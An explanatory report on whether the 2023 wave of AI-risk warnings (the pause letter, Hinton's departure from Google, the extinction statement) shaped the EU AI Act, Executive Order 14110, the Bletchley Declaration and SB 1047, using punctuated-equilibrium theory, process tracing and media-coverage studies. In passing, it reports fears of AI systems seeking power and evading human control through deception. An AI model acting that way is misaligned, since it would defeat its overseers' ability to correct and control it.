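# Did bursts of AI risk coverage shape the AI laws and policies of 2023 and 2024?

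## The warnings of 2023 and the laws and policies that followed

In the spring of 2023, newspapers and broadcasters suddenly gave heavy coverage to warnings that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Over the next eighteen months, the European Union finished its AI Act, the US president signed an executive order on AI, and the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. The California legislature also passed a bill on the largest AI models, but the governor vetoed it.

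The rules came after the alarm, which suggests but does not show that the alarm caused them. The European Commission had already proposed its law in April 2021, and the alarm itself followed a run of new products that officials could try at home and may have reacted to directly. The coverage spike, meaning the short, sharp rise in news coverage and public searches about the risks of AI, may have led to particular provisions, only sped up laws and policies that were coming anyway, or had no effect on them.

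### The warnings, March to May 2023

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and its popularity took EU legislators by surprise, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March 2023. The best-known public warnings about AI came over the next eleven weeks.

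The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter usually known as the pause letter. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It cited risks ranging from propaganda and the automation of jobs to "loss of control of our civilization", and described a race to build systems that even their makers could not reliably control. It also asked policymakers for measures such as new regulators and independent audits.

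Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, also signed. The total later reached 31,810. The early list was unreliable. The institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the text had leaked onto social media before the embargo ended and that some people had maliciously added false names. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign.

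The letter is dated 22 March, but the public debate began a week later. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, dates his signature to 29 March, and a TIME article from the same day refers to the letter as "published today". The difference hardly matters for a law that took three years to negotiate, but it matters a good deal for matching daily counts of news stories against events, because a count that starts on 22 March includes several days on which most journalists had nothing to report.

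Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the TIME article, had argued for about twenty years that AI more intelligent than people would be lethal. He had refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. If anyone built such a system under present conditions, he wrote, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces, and a limit on the computing power that anyone could use for training. He argued that states should enforce the halt, even by bombing a data centre that violated it.

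Geoffrey Hinton's warning drew authority from his research. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on the neural networks behind systems like ChatGPT. On 1 May he announced that he had left Google. He explained on Twitter that he left so he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", as quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He feared that AI systems might soon become more intelligent than people, and that a system able to set its own sub-goals might come to seek power. But he did not want a halt. He told the BBC, in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, that he expected more benefit than harm in the short term, and that he thought China would take the lead if American developers stopped.

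The Center for AI Safety published the shortest of the warnings, its *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May. It is a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of the three companies that a pause would have hit hardest: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, also signed. This time the organisers checked the names through email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

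The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the New York Times that he had not wanted to push a menu of thirty possible interventions, because "it dilutes the message". The *Q&A* (2023) in CJR, the Columbia Journalism Review, says the statement was short because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat was or how to stop it. CJR also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who accused the industry of crying "Look a monster!" to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. In the same piece, John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought the warnings would be useful if they moved governments to start designing controls.

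The famous warnings of spring 2023 differed on what should be done. One called for a six-month pause and another for an indefinite ban, while Hinton opposed stopping, and the one-sentence statement with the most powerful signatories contained no proposal. A politician who read all the coverage would have learned that eminent people were frightened, but not what to put in a law.

In its FAQs, dated 31 March, the Future of Life Institute wrote that the letter had added to "momentum for action", and pointed out that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, had used the letter to press its member states on AI ethics. This was a direct use of the letter by a public body, but UNESCO had already been urging governments to do the same thing, and the institute was judging its own campaign after two days.

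### The official texts and their legal force

Only one of the four texts that matter most here is a law in force, although people often speak of the "AI laws" of 2023 and 2024.

| Text | Kind of document | Main date | Whom it binds | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU regulation | In force from 1 August 2024 | Mainly companies that supply or use AI in the EU | In force, with amendments of July 2026 |
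| Executive Order 14110 | Directive from the US president | 30 October 2023 | Federal agencies and, through them, some AI companies | Without effect since 20 January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration | Joint statement by governments | 1 November 2023 | Nobody | A political statement only |
| SB 1047 | California state bill | Veto of 29 September 2024 | Nobody | Never became law |

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without separate national laws. It went through the full legislative procedure. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a political deal on 8 December 2023, at the end of a 36-hour session. The Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the member states approved it on 21 May. The duties for makers of general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to the warnings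 of 2023, began on 2 August 2025. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A week earlier, an amending regulation had postponed other parts of the Act, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains.

The American text, by contrast, was an executive order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines as a president's written directive to officials of the executive branch. Congress does not vote on such orders, and a later president can withdraw them. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It mostly assigned tasks to federal agencies, but it also required leading AI companies to share safety test results for powerful systems with the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped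 by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

The Bletchley Declaration came out of the British summit at Bletchley Park. In it, governments recognised that the most capable AI models could do serious harm and agreed to work together on the problem. The declaration is not legally binding and sets no duties, deadlines or penalties.

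Both houses of the California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month, so no company ever had to obey it. It is still useful evidence of what legislators were willing to vote for.

### General-purpose models, FLOP and compute thresholds

Until a few years ago, most AI models did one job. Gstrein and colleagues give the example of a model that finds brain tumours in scans from one medical centre but does markedly worse on similar scans from another. The AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many different tasks competently and that other firms can build into their own products. GPT-4 is a general-purpose model, and ChatGPT is a product built on one. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* describes them as models with at least a billion parameters (the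 numbers adjusted during training) that are trained on a large amount of data. Earlier EU drafts and American texts often use "foundation model" for much the same thing.

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) uses a narrower term, "dual-use foundation model." The term covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at seriously dangerous tasks. Examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

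Models of this kind are hard to classify under a law like the AI Act, which mostly sorts AI by use. EU legislators banned some uses, imposed strict requirements on others, such as screening job applicants, and left most alone. Because a model that can do almost anything has no single use, legislators who wanted stricter rules for the most powerful models needed another way to identify them. They chose the amount of computation used in training.

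Training compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Training a model repeats such steps an enormous number of times to adjust its parameters, and the total grows with both the size of the model and the amount of data. A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a legal duty applies. In the AI Act that number is 10^25, a one followed by twenty-five zeros. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second, roughly the peak speed of the best AI chips on sale in 2023, would take about 317 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would take about twelve days, though in practice it would take longer because chips are idle much of the time until data reaches them. The Commission estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions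 of euros.

Under Article 51 of the Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities". This places it in the systemic-risk tier, which imposes stricter duties on the most capable general-purpose models. The model's maker must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The maker must also test the model, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission can place a model below the threshold in the same tier if its abilities or reach are comparable. It can also change the threshold as technology advances, and must do so when necessary. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

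Such a rule is appealing partly because developers plan their computing in advance, so they can tell before training ends, and often before it starts, whether a model will cross the threshold. Its weakness is that it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do, and better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations. The idea of using computation as a yardstick predates the pause campaign. When critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean, the Future of Life Institute replied in its FAQs that most researchers already regarded total training computation as a good proxy for power.

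### Four things that coverage might change

The claim that media coverage "shaped AI policy" can mean at least four things.

Coverage could have shaped AI laws and policies in four ways. It could have changed the policy agenda, meaning the problems officials were working on. It could have changed the timing, so that officials acted in October, for example, instead of the following summer. It could have changed the content, meaning what a text requires and of whom. Finally, it could have made the requirements stricter or looser, by moving a threshold, widening an exemption or turning a duty into a recommendation.

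People who argue about 2023 tend to confuse these, usually by treating influence on the agenda as influence on the content. Hearings, speeches and new bills are good evidence that officials had taken up a subject but poor evidence about what they then wrote, because a minister who decides that something must be done about AI will often use a proposal that already exists. The opening section of Biden's order, for example, lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weakened competition and risks to national security, but not extinction. The evasion of human control appears further down, in the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Someone who believes that the warnings helped to bring about the order would still have to show, clause by clause, which parts they influenced.

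Coverage can also change the timing of a law or policy without changing its content. If it led a government to publish a finished draft six months early, the coverage mattered even though the draft stayed the same. In a long legislative procedure, coverage might instead add a new chapter to the text without altering the timetable. For the EU, the dates nearly settle the agenda question, since the Commission made its proposal almost two years before the pause letter. Answering the other three questions requires, respectively, the timetable that officials were working to before the spring of 2023, the successive drafts, and the thresholds and exemptions in each draft.

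Strictness needs separate treatment because two texts can contain the same duty but apply it to very different numbers of companies. If legislators had set the AI Act's threshold at 10^26 operations instead of 10^25, the obligations in the systemic-risk tier could have stayed the same, but a training run would have had to be ten times larger before a model was presumed to belong in that tier. Exemptions also limit how many companies must comply. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters and other technical details is exempt from the Act's duty to draw up documentation for regulators and other firms, unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier. Coverage could even expand a law's content while reducing its strictness, if alarm brought a new duty into a draft and the fight over that duty ended with a threshold so high that few firms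 had to comply.

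## What punctuated equilibrium theory predicts, and how to tell cause from coincidence

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed a theory of how sudden attention changes policy. They studied why most American policies hardly change from one year to the next while a few change drastically. They took the theory's name, punctuated equilibrium, from palaeontology, where Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould had used it for species that stay much the same for very long periods and then change quickly. The theory gives good reasons to expect that a spike in coverage could change the policy agenda, but it is much less help in working out whether the 2023 spike produced a given clause in a law or policy. To work that out, researchers need evidence from inside the case and a method for weighing it, called process tracing.

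### From settled policy to sudden change

The theory starts from a shortage of attention. A modern government is responsible for thousands of subjects, but a president or a parliament can seriously consider only a few at a time. The rest go to small communities of specialists, such as civil servants, committee members and lobbyists, who work in parallel, mostly out of public view. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, treat this division of labour as a main reason policy is usually stable. The specialists bargain with one another and make small adjustments.

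A community of specialists is safest from outside interference when most people share a favourable picture of its work. Baumgartner and Jones call this picture, which mixes facts and emotional associations, the policy image. American civilian nuclear power was once associated with economic progress and technical expertise, so outsiders saw little reason to get involved and a small group of specialists controlled the subject. Baumgartner and Jones call this kind of control a policy monopoly. The group can hold off pressure for years by making small corrections.

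The monopoly becomes vulnerable when the image changes. With nuclear power, opponents drew attention to danger and environmental damage, and the specialists began to lose control. This could happen without anyone changing their values because, according to Jones, people can attend to only one or two sides of a complicated subject at a time. A politician who had always cared about both cheap electricity and safety might vote differently once the debate focused on safety.

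A new image also brings in new decision-makers. People who had left nuclear power to engineers may feel entitled to an opinion once it is seen as a matter of public safety. The American system gives campaigners who have failed with one institution many others to try, such as a court, a different committee or a state legislature. In the EU, a subject can similarly reach the agenda either from national leaders at the top or from expert working groups at the bottom.

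From this point attention can reinforce itself. Newspapers report on hearings, the hearings attract more reporters, and politicians who had ignored the subject join in because their rivals have. With this positive feedback, an early change, sometimes a small one, makes later changes larger. Eventually politicians pass a law or set up an agency and move on. Specialists then take over the subject again, but they are often different specialists working under new rules, which can outlast the attention that produced them.

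Baumgartner and colleagues illustrate the sequence with American crime policy. Before the late 1960s the federal government had little to do with ordinary crime. Then press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings about crime all rose together, while crime was rising and many cities had riots. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards the three measures of attention stopped moving together. Even in this standard case, the theory's proponents concede that they cannot tell whether the press, the public or Congress was the main cause, because each was reacting to the others.

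The theory would predict that AI's image changes first, then the issue moves from technical specialists to presidents and prime ministers, and then a cluster of official actions follows within a short time. AI already had several competing images. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, distinguishes three in American debate between 2017 and 2019: AI as a source of economic growth, as a contest with China and as an ethical problem. Schiff adds that a safety image became more popular later. The theory fits AI imperfectly, however, because its standard cases concern subjects that specialists had controlled for decades. AI policy was young in 2022, and the United States had little settled policy to disrupt.

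A more serious difficulty is that all of these predictions would also hold if politicians had reacted to ChatGPT itself and ignored the warnings. A new product can change a technology's image just as a campaign can, and it can generate press coverage at the same time. So if the events of 2023 fit the theory, that would show that attention mattered, but not which source of attention mattered or whether press coverage added anything.

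### Friction and disproportionate response

In their later work Jones and Baumgartner moved from the story of particular subjects to a general model of how governments handle information. The older view, incrementalism, was that officials start from last year's policy and adjust it slightly. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, write the simplest version as

P(t) = P(t−1) + e(t)

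where P(t) is policy this year, P(t−1) is policy last year and e(t) is a random adjustment. In their view this model leaves out how officials decide on the adjustment. Officials receive far more information than they can use, from agencies, lobbyists, researchers and voters. An ideal official would weigh all of it, and the response would be in proportion to the problem. Real officials tend to fix on one indicator and neglect others until a neglected one becomes impossible to ignore. Jones and Baumgartner's example is the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Policymakers had plenty of information about problems there but treated it as irrelevant until photographs appeared.

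Institutions add to the delay. Before a government can act, somebody has to notice the problem, learn about it and persuade enough people to agree, and each step takes effort. Jones and Baumgartner compare these obstacles to friction. A weak signal does not overcome them, so little happens and the problem grows. When the pressure is strong enough, the response is often larger than the latest event would justify, partly because it makes up for earlier inaction and partly because people who might have blocked a small change join a popular movement for a big one.

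A simulation that ran for a million periods tested the idea. In each period, an imaginary government received a random signal. If that signal and the backlog of unanswered earlier signals together exceeded a threshold, the government responded in full. Otherwise it responded only in part, and the rest was added to the backlog. Later signals in the opposite direction could reduce the backlog. With any appreciable friction, the simulation produced long quiet stretches and occasional large jumps.

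Friction matters when comparing the official texts on AI because an executive order needs only a president's signature, whereas the AI Act had to go through the full legislative procedure. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that friction increases at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, so it is easier to get a hearing than a law. Even if coverage had been equally influential everywhere, we would expect hearings and declarations within months and statutes much later, if at all. The speed of the British summit is therefore poor evidence that the coverage had more influence in London than in Brussels.

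### The statistical signature

If policy really does alternate between stillness and bursts, a long record of policy changes should have a recognisable shape. Most changes should be tiny, a few should be enormous, and there should be fewer medium-sized ones than in a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Statisticians measure this with kurtosis:

kurtosis = m₄ / m₂²

Here m₂ is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and m₄ is the fourth central moment, the average of the same distances raised to the fourth power. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Distributions with higher kurtosis are called leptokurtic and usually have a narrow peak and heavy tails.

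Suppose a government changes a budget twenty times. Eighteen changes have size 1, half up and half down, and two have size 10, one up and one down. The mean change is zero.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, m₂ | (18 × 1² + 2 × 10²) / 20 | 10.9 |
| Fourth central moment, m₄ | (18 × 1⁴ + 2 × 10⁴) / 20 | 1,000.9 |
| Kurtosis | 1,000.9 / 10.9² | about 8.4 |

The two large changes account for 99.9% of the fourth moment. This makes kurtosis good at finding bursts but very sensitive to a few extreme values, which may be errors in the data. Many researchers therefore prefer L-kurtosis, a ratio that doesn't raise the changes to a power. The numerator starts with the gap between the largest and smallest changes in a group of four, minus three times the gap between the middle two. This difference is averaged over all possible groups of four and divided by four. The denominator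 is half the average gap between two changes, taken over all possible pairs. A normal distribution gives about 0.12, and the twenty budget changes give about 0.51.

Changes in real budgets follow the predicted pattern. Baumgartner and colleagues collected the annual percentage changes in sixty categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003. They found that many changes clustered around the middle of the distribution, few were moderate and a surprising number were very large. Other researchers found similar patterns in Britain, France, Germany, Denmark and Belgium, and in American states and Texas school districts.

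Jones and Baumgartner also showed that disproportionate attention can produce this shape. They generated 10,000 random values for each of five non-normal indicators. When they weighted all five equally, the sum had a kurtosis of 2.94, close to the normal distribution's 3. When they gave one indicator a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each, kurtosis rose to 5.65. To imitate a system that ignores weak signals and overreacts to strong ones, they cubed a set of normally distributed inputs, which raised kurtosis from 3 to 36. Cubing the results again, to represent a second layer of obstacles, raised it to 977. Their simulation of friction alone produced a less extreme distribution than real budgets have. They attributed the difference to positive feedback and the limits of human attention, which that simulation left out.

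None of this identifies the cause of a particular burst. The kurtosis of the twenty budget changes is 8.4 regardless of their order, or of whether a newspaper campaign, a war or a clerical reform led to the two large ones. Segal and Baumgartner (2024), in *How budgets change*, point out that virtually all tests of the theory have examined distributions of annual changes in this way, which discards the chronology needed to establish what came before what.

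The shape of the distribution may not show that a government responded disproportionately. Desmarais (2019), in *Punctuated Equilibrium or Incrementalism in Policymaking*, found that the variance of inputs such as public opinion differs from one period to another. That undermines the usual test, because a mixture of low-variance and high-variance periods can look like a series of bursts. For example, if half of all changes come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and half from one with a standard deviation of 3, the combined kurtosis is about 4.9, even though every change could have been a proportional response to events.

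Other researchers have questioned whether a single measure can describe both stability and bursts of change. *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change* (Fernández-i-Marín et al., 2019) measured the two separately in thirteen European countries between 1980 and 2013. Economic crises made bursts less likely in policy areas remote from the economy, but the bursts that did occur in those areas tended to be especially extreme. The periods of stability may be changing too. *The decline of incrementalism in U.S. lawmaking* (Lewallen, 2024) argues that congressional reforms in the 1990s disrupted many of the processes that had kept policy change small.

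The statistical test cannot be used for AI. Four official texts provide at most four observations, and there is no common unit for comparing a regulation with a declaration. Even if there were, the kurtosis of four numbers cannot exceed 7/3, or about 2.3, however extreme one of them is, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Researchers could eventually compile and test decades of changes in technology law. The result would show whether technology policy moves in bursts, but it would not explain why legislators wrote a particular duty in 2023.

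### Why attention does not choose the clause

Punctuated equilibrium theory mainly explains when large changes become possible, and explains much less about what they will contain. Baumgartner and colleagues write that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". They also note that an issue must reach the agenda for a major change to happen, but that this does not guarantee one, since opponents often weaken a reform at the decision stage.

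More attention also doesn't necessarily help the people who asked for it, because widening a debate brings in new participants, some of whom may be on the other side. Baumgartner and colleagues describe research by Virginie Guiraudon on immigration policy in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the EU. Groups defending immigrants' rights won victories in national courts, but their opponents took the dispute to the EU and limited those gains. Public alarm about AI could have strengthened campaigners for a pause, officials who wanted tests of AI models, companies that hoped for light rules, or politicians worried about China.

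John Kingdon's account of policymaking in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) fills part of this gap. It describes three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should deal with, often because of a crisis or a striking report. In the policy stream, specialists develop and revise proposals, sometimes for many years before anyone in power wants them. The political stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy window opens when the three come together. It may close within months, so politicians have little time to invent anything and take an existing proposal that looks workable. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for the people who promote such proposals, and who may have favoured a solution long before the problem that made it popular arose.

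If Kingdon is right, most of the provisions that legislators adopted in 2023 should be older than the coverage, because nobody can design, negotiate and draft a new regulatory system in a few weeks. A provision's age would therefore not rule out a large effect from the coverage. Sudden alarm about AI might be the only reason that a proposal from a five-year-old think tank report became law.

If a proposal was already in an official draft before the coverage began, people with the power to act had taken it up, so the coverage is very unlikely to have brought it to their attention. An earlier published paper shows only that the idea existed. Measuring the influence of coverage therefore requires knowing both who first thought of a provision and when officials committed to it.

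### Three rival explanations

An explanation can be tested only against a definite rival. In *Understanding Bayesianism*, Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) warn researchers against claims of the form "X matters for Y", which are so vague that almost any evidence fits them and two of them can easily both be true. They recommend writing out explanations that cannot all be true, even if several of them include the same causes. For each provision in the AI laws and policies, one can do this by asking what would have happened without the spike in coverage.

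- **Causation:** officials would have left the provision out, or would have made it substantially weaker, stronger or different.
- **Acceleration:** officials would have adopted substantially the same provision, but later.
- **Coincidence:** officials would have adopted substantially the same provision at about the same time.

Coincidence here includes common causes as well as chance. For example, the release of ChatGPT might have led both to the newspaper articles and to a new chapter in a law.

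The definitions apply to one provision at a time. A single law might contain a reporting duty that the coverage caused, a testing requirement that it sped up and a copyright rule that had nothing to do with it. Coverage can also be one of several causes. If both ChatGPT and the warnings were necessary for a new duty, the warnings still count as a cause, because the duty would not have existed without them.

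### Process tracing

Nobody can rerun 2023 without the pause letter, but process tracing is one way to test causal claims within a single case. It looks for evidence that we would expect under one explanation but not under its rivals. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts these tests into four kinds according to what follows from passing or failing them.

A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain plausible. If coverage caused a provision, officials must not have settled on that provision before the coverage began. An agreed draft from 2022 with the same wording would all but rule out coverage as the cause. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because everything that officials first wrote after March 2023 passes, including clauses that have nothing to do with the warnings.

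A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would strongly support causation if found, such as an internal memo from May 2023 telling a drafter to add a duty because the pause letter had alarmed the minister. Failing to find such a memo would prove little, since most officials do not write down such reasons and governments release few of the memos that do exist.

Most of the evidence is weaker than either of these. A minister's mention of the extinction statement in a speech is what Collier calls a straw in the wind, because ministers mention topical things whatever their reasons for acting. A doubly decisive test supports one explanation and eliminates the others. Minutes showing that negotiators rejected a clause in February, then accepted it in April and gave the letter as their reason, would come close to meeting that standard, but such documents are rare.

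Blatter, in *Taking terminology and timing seriously*, adds a useful category, the "confession", in which participants explain their own motives. Confessions about 2023 need care because campaigners have an interest in taking credit for a law, and officials may prefer to appear either responsive to the public or unmoved by headlines, depending on the audience. A statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when a campaigner admits that a clause was already in the draft.

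### The odds rule

The named tests are a convenient shorthand, but real evidence varies in strength by degrees. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, who had earlier written of hoop tests as necessary and smoking-gun tests as sufficient, later called that language misleading, because no evidence makes an explanation completely certain or completely impossible. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, go further and regard the four categories as unnecessary. They would rather ask directly how likely each piece of evidence is under each explanation, and combine the answers with Bayes' rule. In the form that uses odds, the rule is

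P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

H₁ and H₂ are two rival explanations, and E is the evidence. The left side is the odds of H₁ against H₂ after seeing the evidence, and the first bracket is the odds before seeing it. The second bracket, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the evidence would be if H₁ were true than if H₂ were. If the ratio is 1, even dramatic evidence doesn't help us choose between the explanations.

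In an invented example, a researcher wants to know why a law requires AI companies to report serious accidents, and begins by treating causation, acceleration and coincidence as equally likely. She finds a memo from May 2023 in which an official writes that the pause letter persuaded ministers to include the duty. She estimates the chance of finding such a memo at 20% if the coverage caused the duty, 4% if it only hastened it and 2% if it had no effect. The last two are above zero because officials sometimes exaggerate. She later finds a draft from November 2022, approved by the same ministers, that contains the same duty. She puts the chance of finding such a draft at 50% if the coverage hastened the duty or had no effect, but at only 2% if the coverage caused it, because ministers would have had to drop the duty over the winter and then bring it back because of the letter.

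| | Causation | Acceleration | Coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of finding the memo | 20% | 4% | 2% |
| Probability after the memo | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| Chance of finding the earlier draft | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| Probability after both | 12% | 59% | 29% |

The memo raises the odds of causation against coincidence from 1:1 to 10:1. The earlier draft then multiplies them by 0.04, which lowers them to 0.4:1. A researcher who had stopped at the memo would have reported a strong case for causation. The draft does not help her distinguish acceleration from coincidence, because it is equally likely under both. For that, she would need the timetable that ministers were following before the spring.

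The order in which a researcher finds the documents does not affect the final result, provided she judges each new piece in light of what she already knows. Otherwise she could count the same information twice. If three newspapers report one interview with one official, the second and third reports add almost nothing. Bennett also points out that several weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case if they are independent of one another, much as a long run of tosses can reveal a biased coin.

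The method's weakness is that the researcher makes up the percentages. Even in serious work they rest on judgement, and two careful people may disagree about whether an official would write such a memo 2% or 10% of the time. Some methodologists object that the arithmetic gives a false impression of precision, and Fairfield and Charman accept that the numbers are quite arbitrary. The method's advantage is that it lets a critic dispute one figure, such as the chance of a misleading memo, instead of the whole history of the law. If that chance were 10% instead of 2%, the memo would only double the odds of causation against coincidence.

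Exact percentages for the real texts of 2023 and 2024 would add little, because so many of the relevant documents are still not public. The right question about each draft, speech or interview is still how surprising it would be if the coverage had made no difference.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A provision's appearance after the spike, the observation that people cite most often, is consistent with all three explanations.

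| Evidence | Favours causation | Favours acceleration | Favours coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official drafts | Officials had omitted or rejected the provision before the spike and added it soon afterwards | An official draft from before the spike already had substantially the same provision | The same as for acceleration, so drafts alone cannot separate the two |
| Timetable | Little help on its own | Officials finished ahead of a schedule that they had set before the spike | Officials kept to that schedule or fell behind it |
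| Insiders' accounts | Participants with nothing to gain say that the warnings led them to add or change the provision | Participants say that the warnings won them time, staff or political support for work already under way | Participants point to products, lobbying or commitments that would have had the same effect without the coverage |
| Wording | The provision shares unusual details with a warning, and earlier proposals lack them | The provision follows a text that officials were already preparing | The provision follows earlier laws or proposals and has nothing distinctive in common with the warnings |
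| Other jurisdictions | Similar governments that saw less coverage did not adopt the provision | Similar governments that saw less coverage adopted it later | Similar governments adopted it at about the same time, whatever the coverage |

The last comparison is the hardest to make. The letters and interviews of 2023 circulated in English around the world within hours, so no government that followed AI closely missed them. The comparison therefore has to be between places with more and less coverage, which also differed in their legal systems, their technology industries and how far their plans had advanced. It also has to allow for imitation. If one government acted because of the coverage and a second copied the first, the coverage affected both, even if hardly anyone in the second country had read about the risk of extinction.

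## Studies that measure coverage and test whether policymakers follow it

To compare periods or places with more and less coverage, researchers have to count the coverage, and the result depends heavily on what they count. They have counted news about ChatGPT, about the dangers of AI in general and about human extinction, with varying precision. Only the extinction stories closely match the famous warnings of 2023. Far fewer studies test whether policymakers followed the coverage, and the most detailed one uses data that end almost three years before ChatGPT appeared.

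### Coverage of ChatGPT and coverage of catastrophe

The largest European count comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the European Parliament's research service. Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used an automatic news monitor to collect 293,729 articles on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Mainstream outlets around the world published the articles between January 2022 and July 2025. They published fewer than 1,000 a month throughout 2022. The monthly number had increased twelvefold by June 2023, then fluctuated, and had nearly halved by March 2025.

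News coverage of generative AI rose steeply and then fell slowly, and most of it was not alarming. A machine-learning classifier rated fewer than 30% of the mainstream articles as negative. Positive articles, many of them about technical progress or investment in start-ups, were the largest group throughout the period. A minister who followed the news in June 2023 would have seen far more about AI than a year earlier, much of it positive.

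*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) measured talk of danger using frame semantics, a method that groups words by the kind of situation they evoke, so that "risk", "harm" and "safe" can all count as signs of a risky situation. The share of AI articles containing at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% before the release of ChatGPT to 44.8% afterwards. That increase is small compared with the twelvefold rise in the volume of AI news. If both figures held for the same set of newspapers, the number of articles mentioning danger would have risen about fourteenfold, nearly all of it because there was more AI news overall. The measure is also loose, since the word "problem" accounted for 82% of the occurrences of one frame, and those passages rarely mentioned AI explicitly.

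Extinction was a small part of AI news coverage. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected the text of 42,853 English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find the 16,312 articles that described some harm and to sort the harms into categories. Existential risk, which included loss of control over AI as well as extinction, appeared in 7.24% of those 16,312 articles, or about 2.8% of all the articles collected. Societal risks, such as job losses and election manipulation, appeared in 50.6% of the articles describing harm, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%.

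These percentages are approximate. The researchers could not retrieve about three quarters of the articles they had selected, often because of paywalls, so subscription newspapers are probably under-represented. GPT-4o's labels also differed from those of human coders fairly often, although the researchers dropped the categories in which it missed more than 30% of cases. The figures are also averages over 34 months, which is a bigger problem for dating the coverage spike, because the share could have been much higher in May 2023 and close to zero a year earlier.

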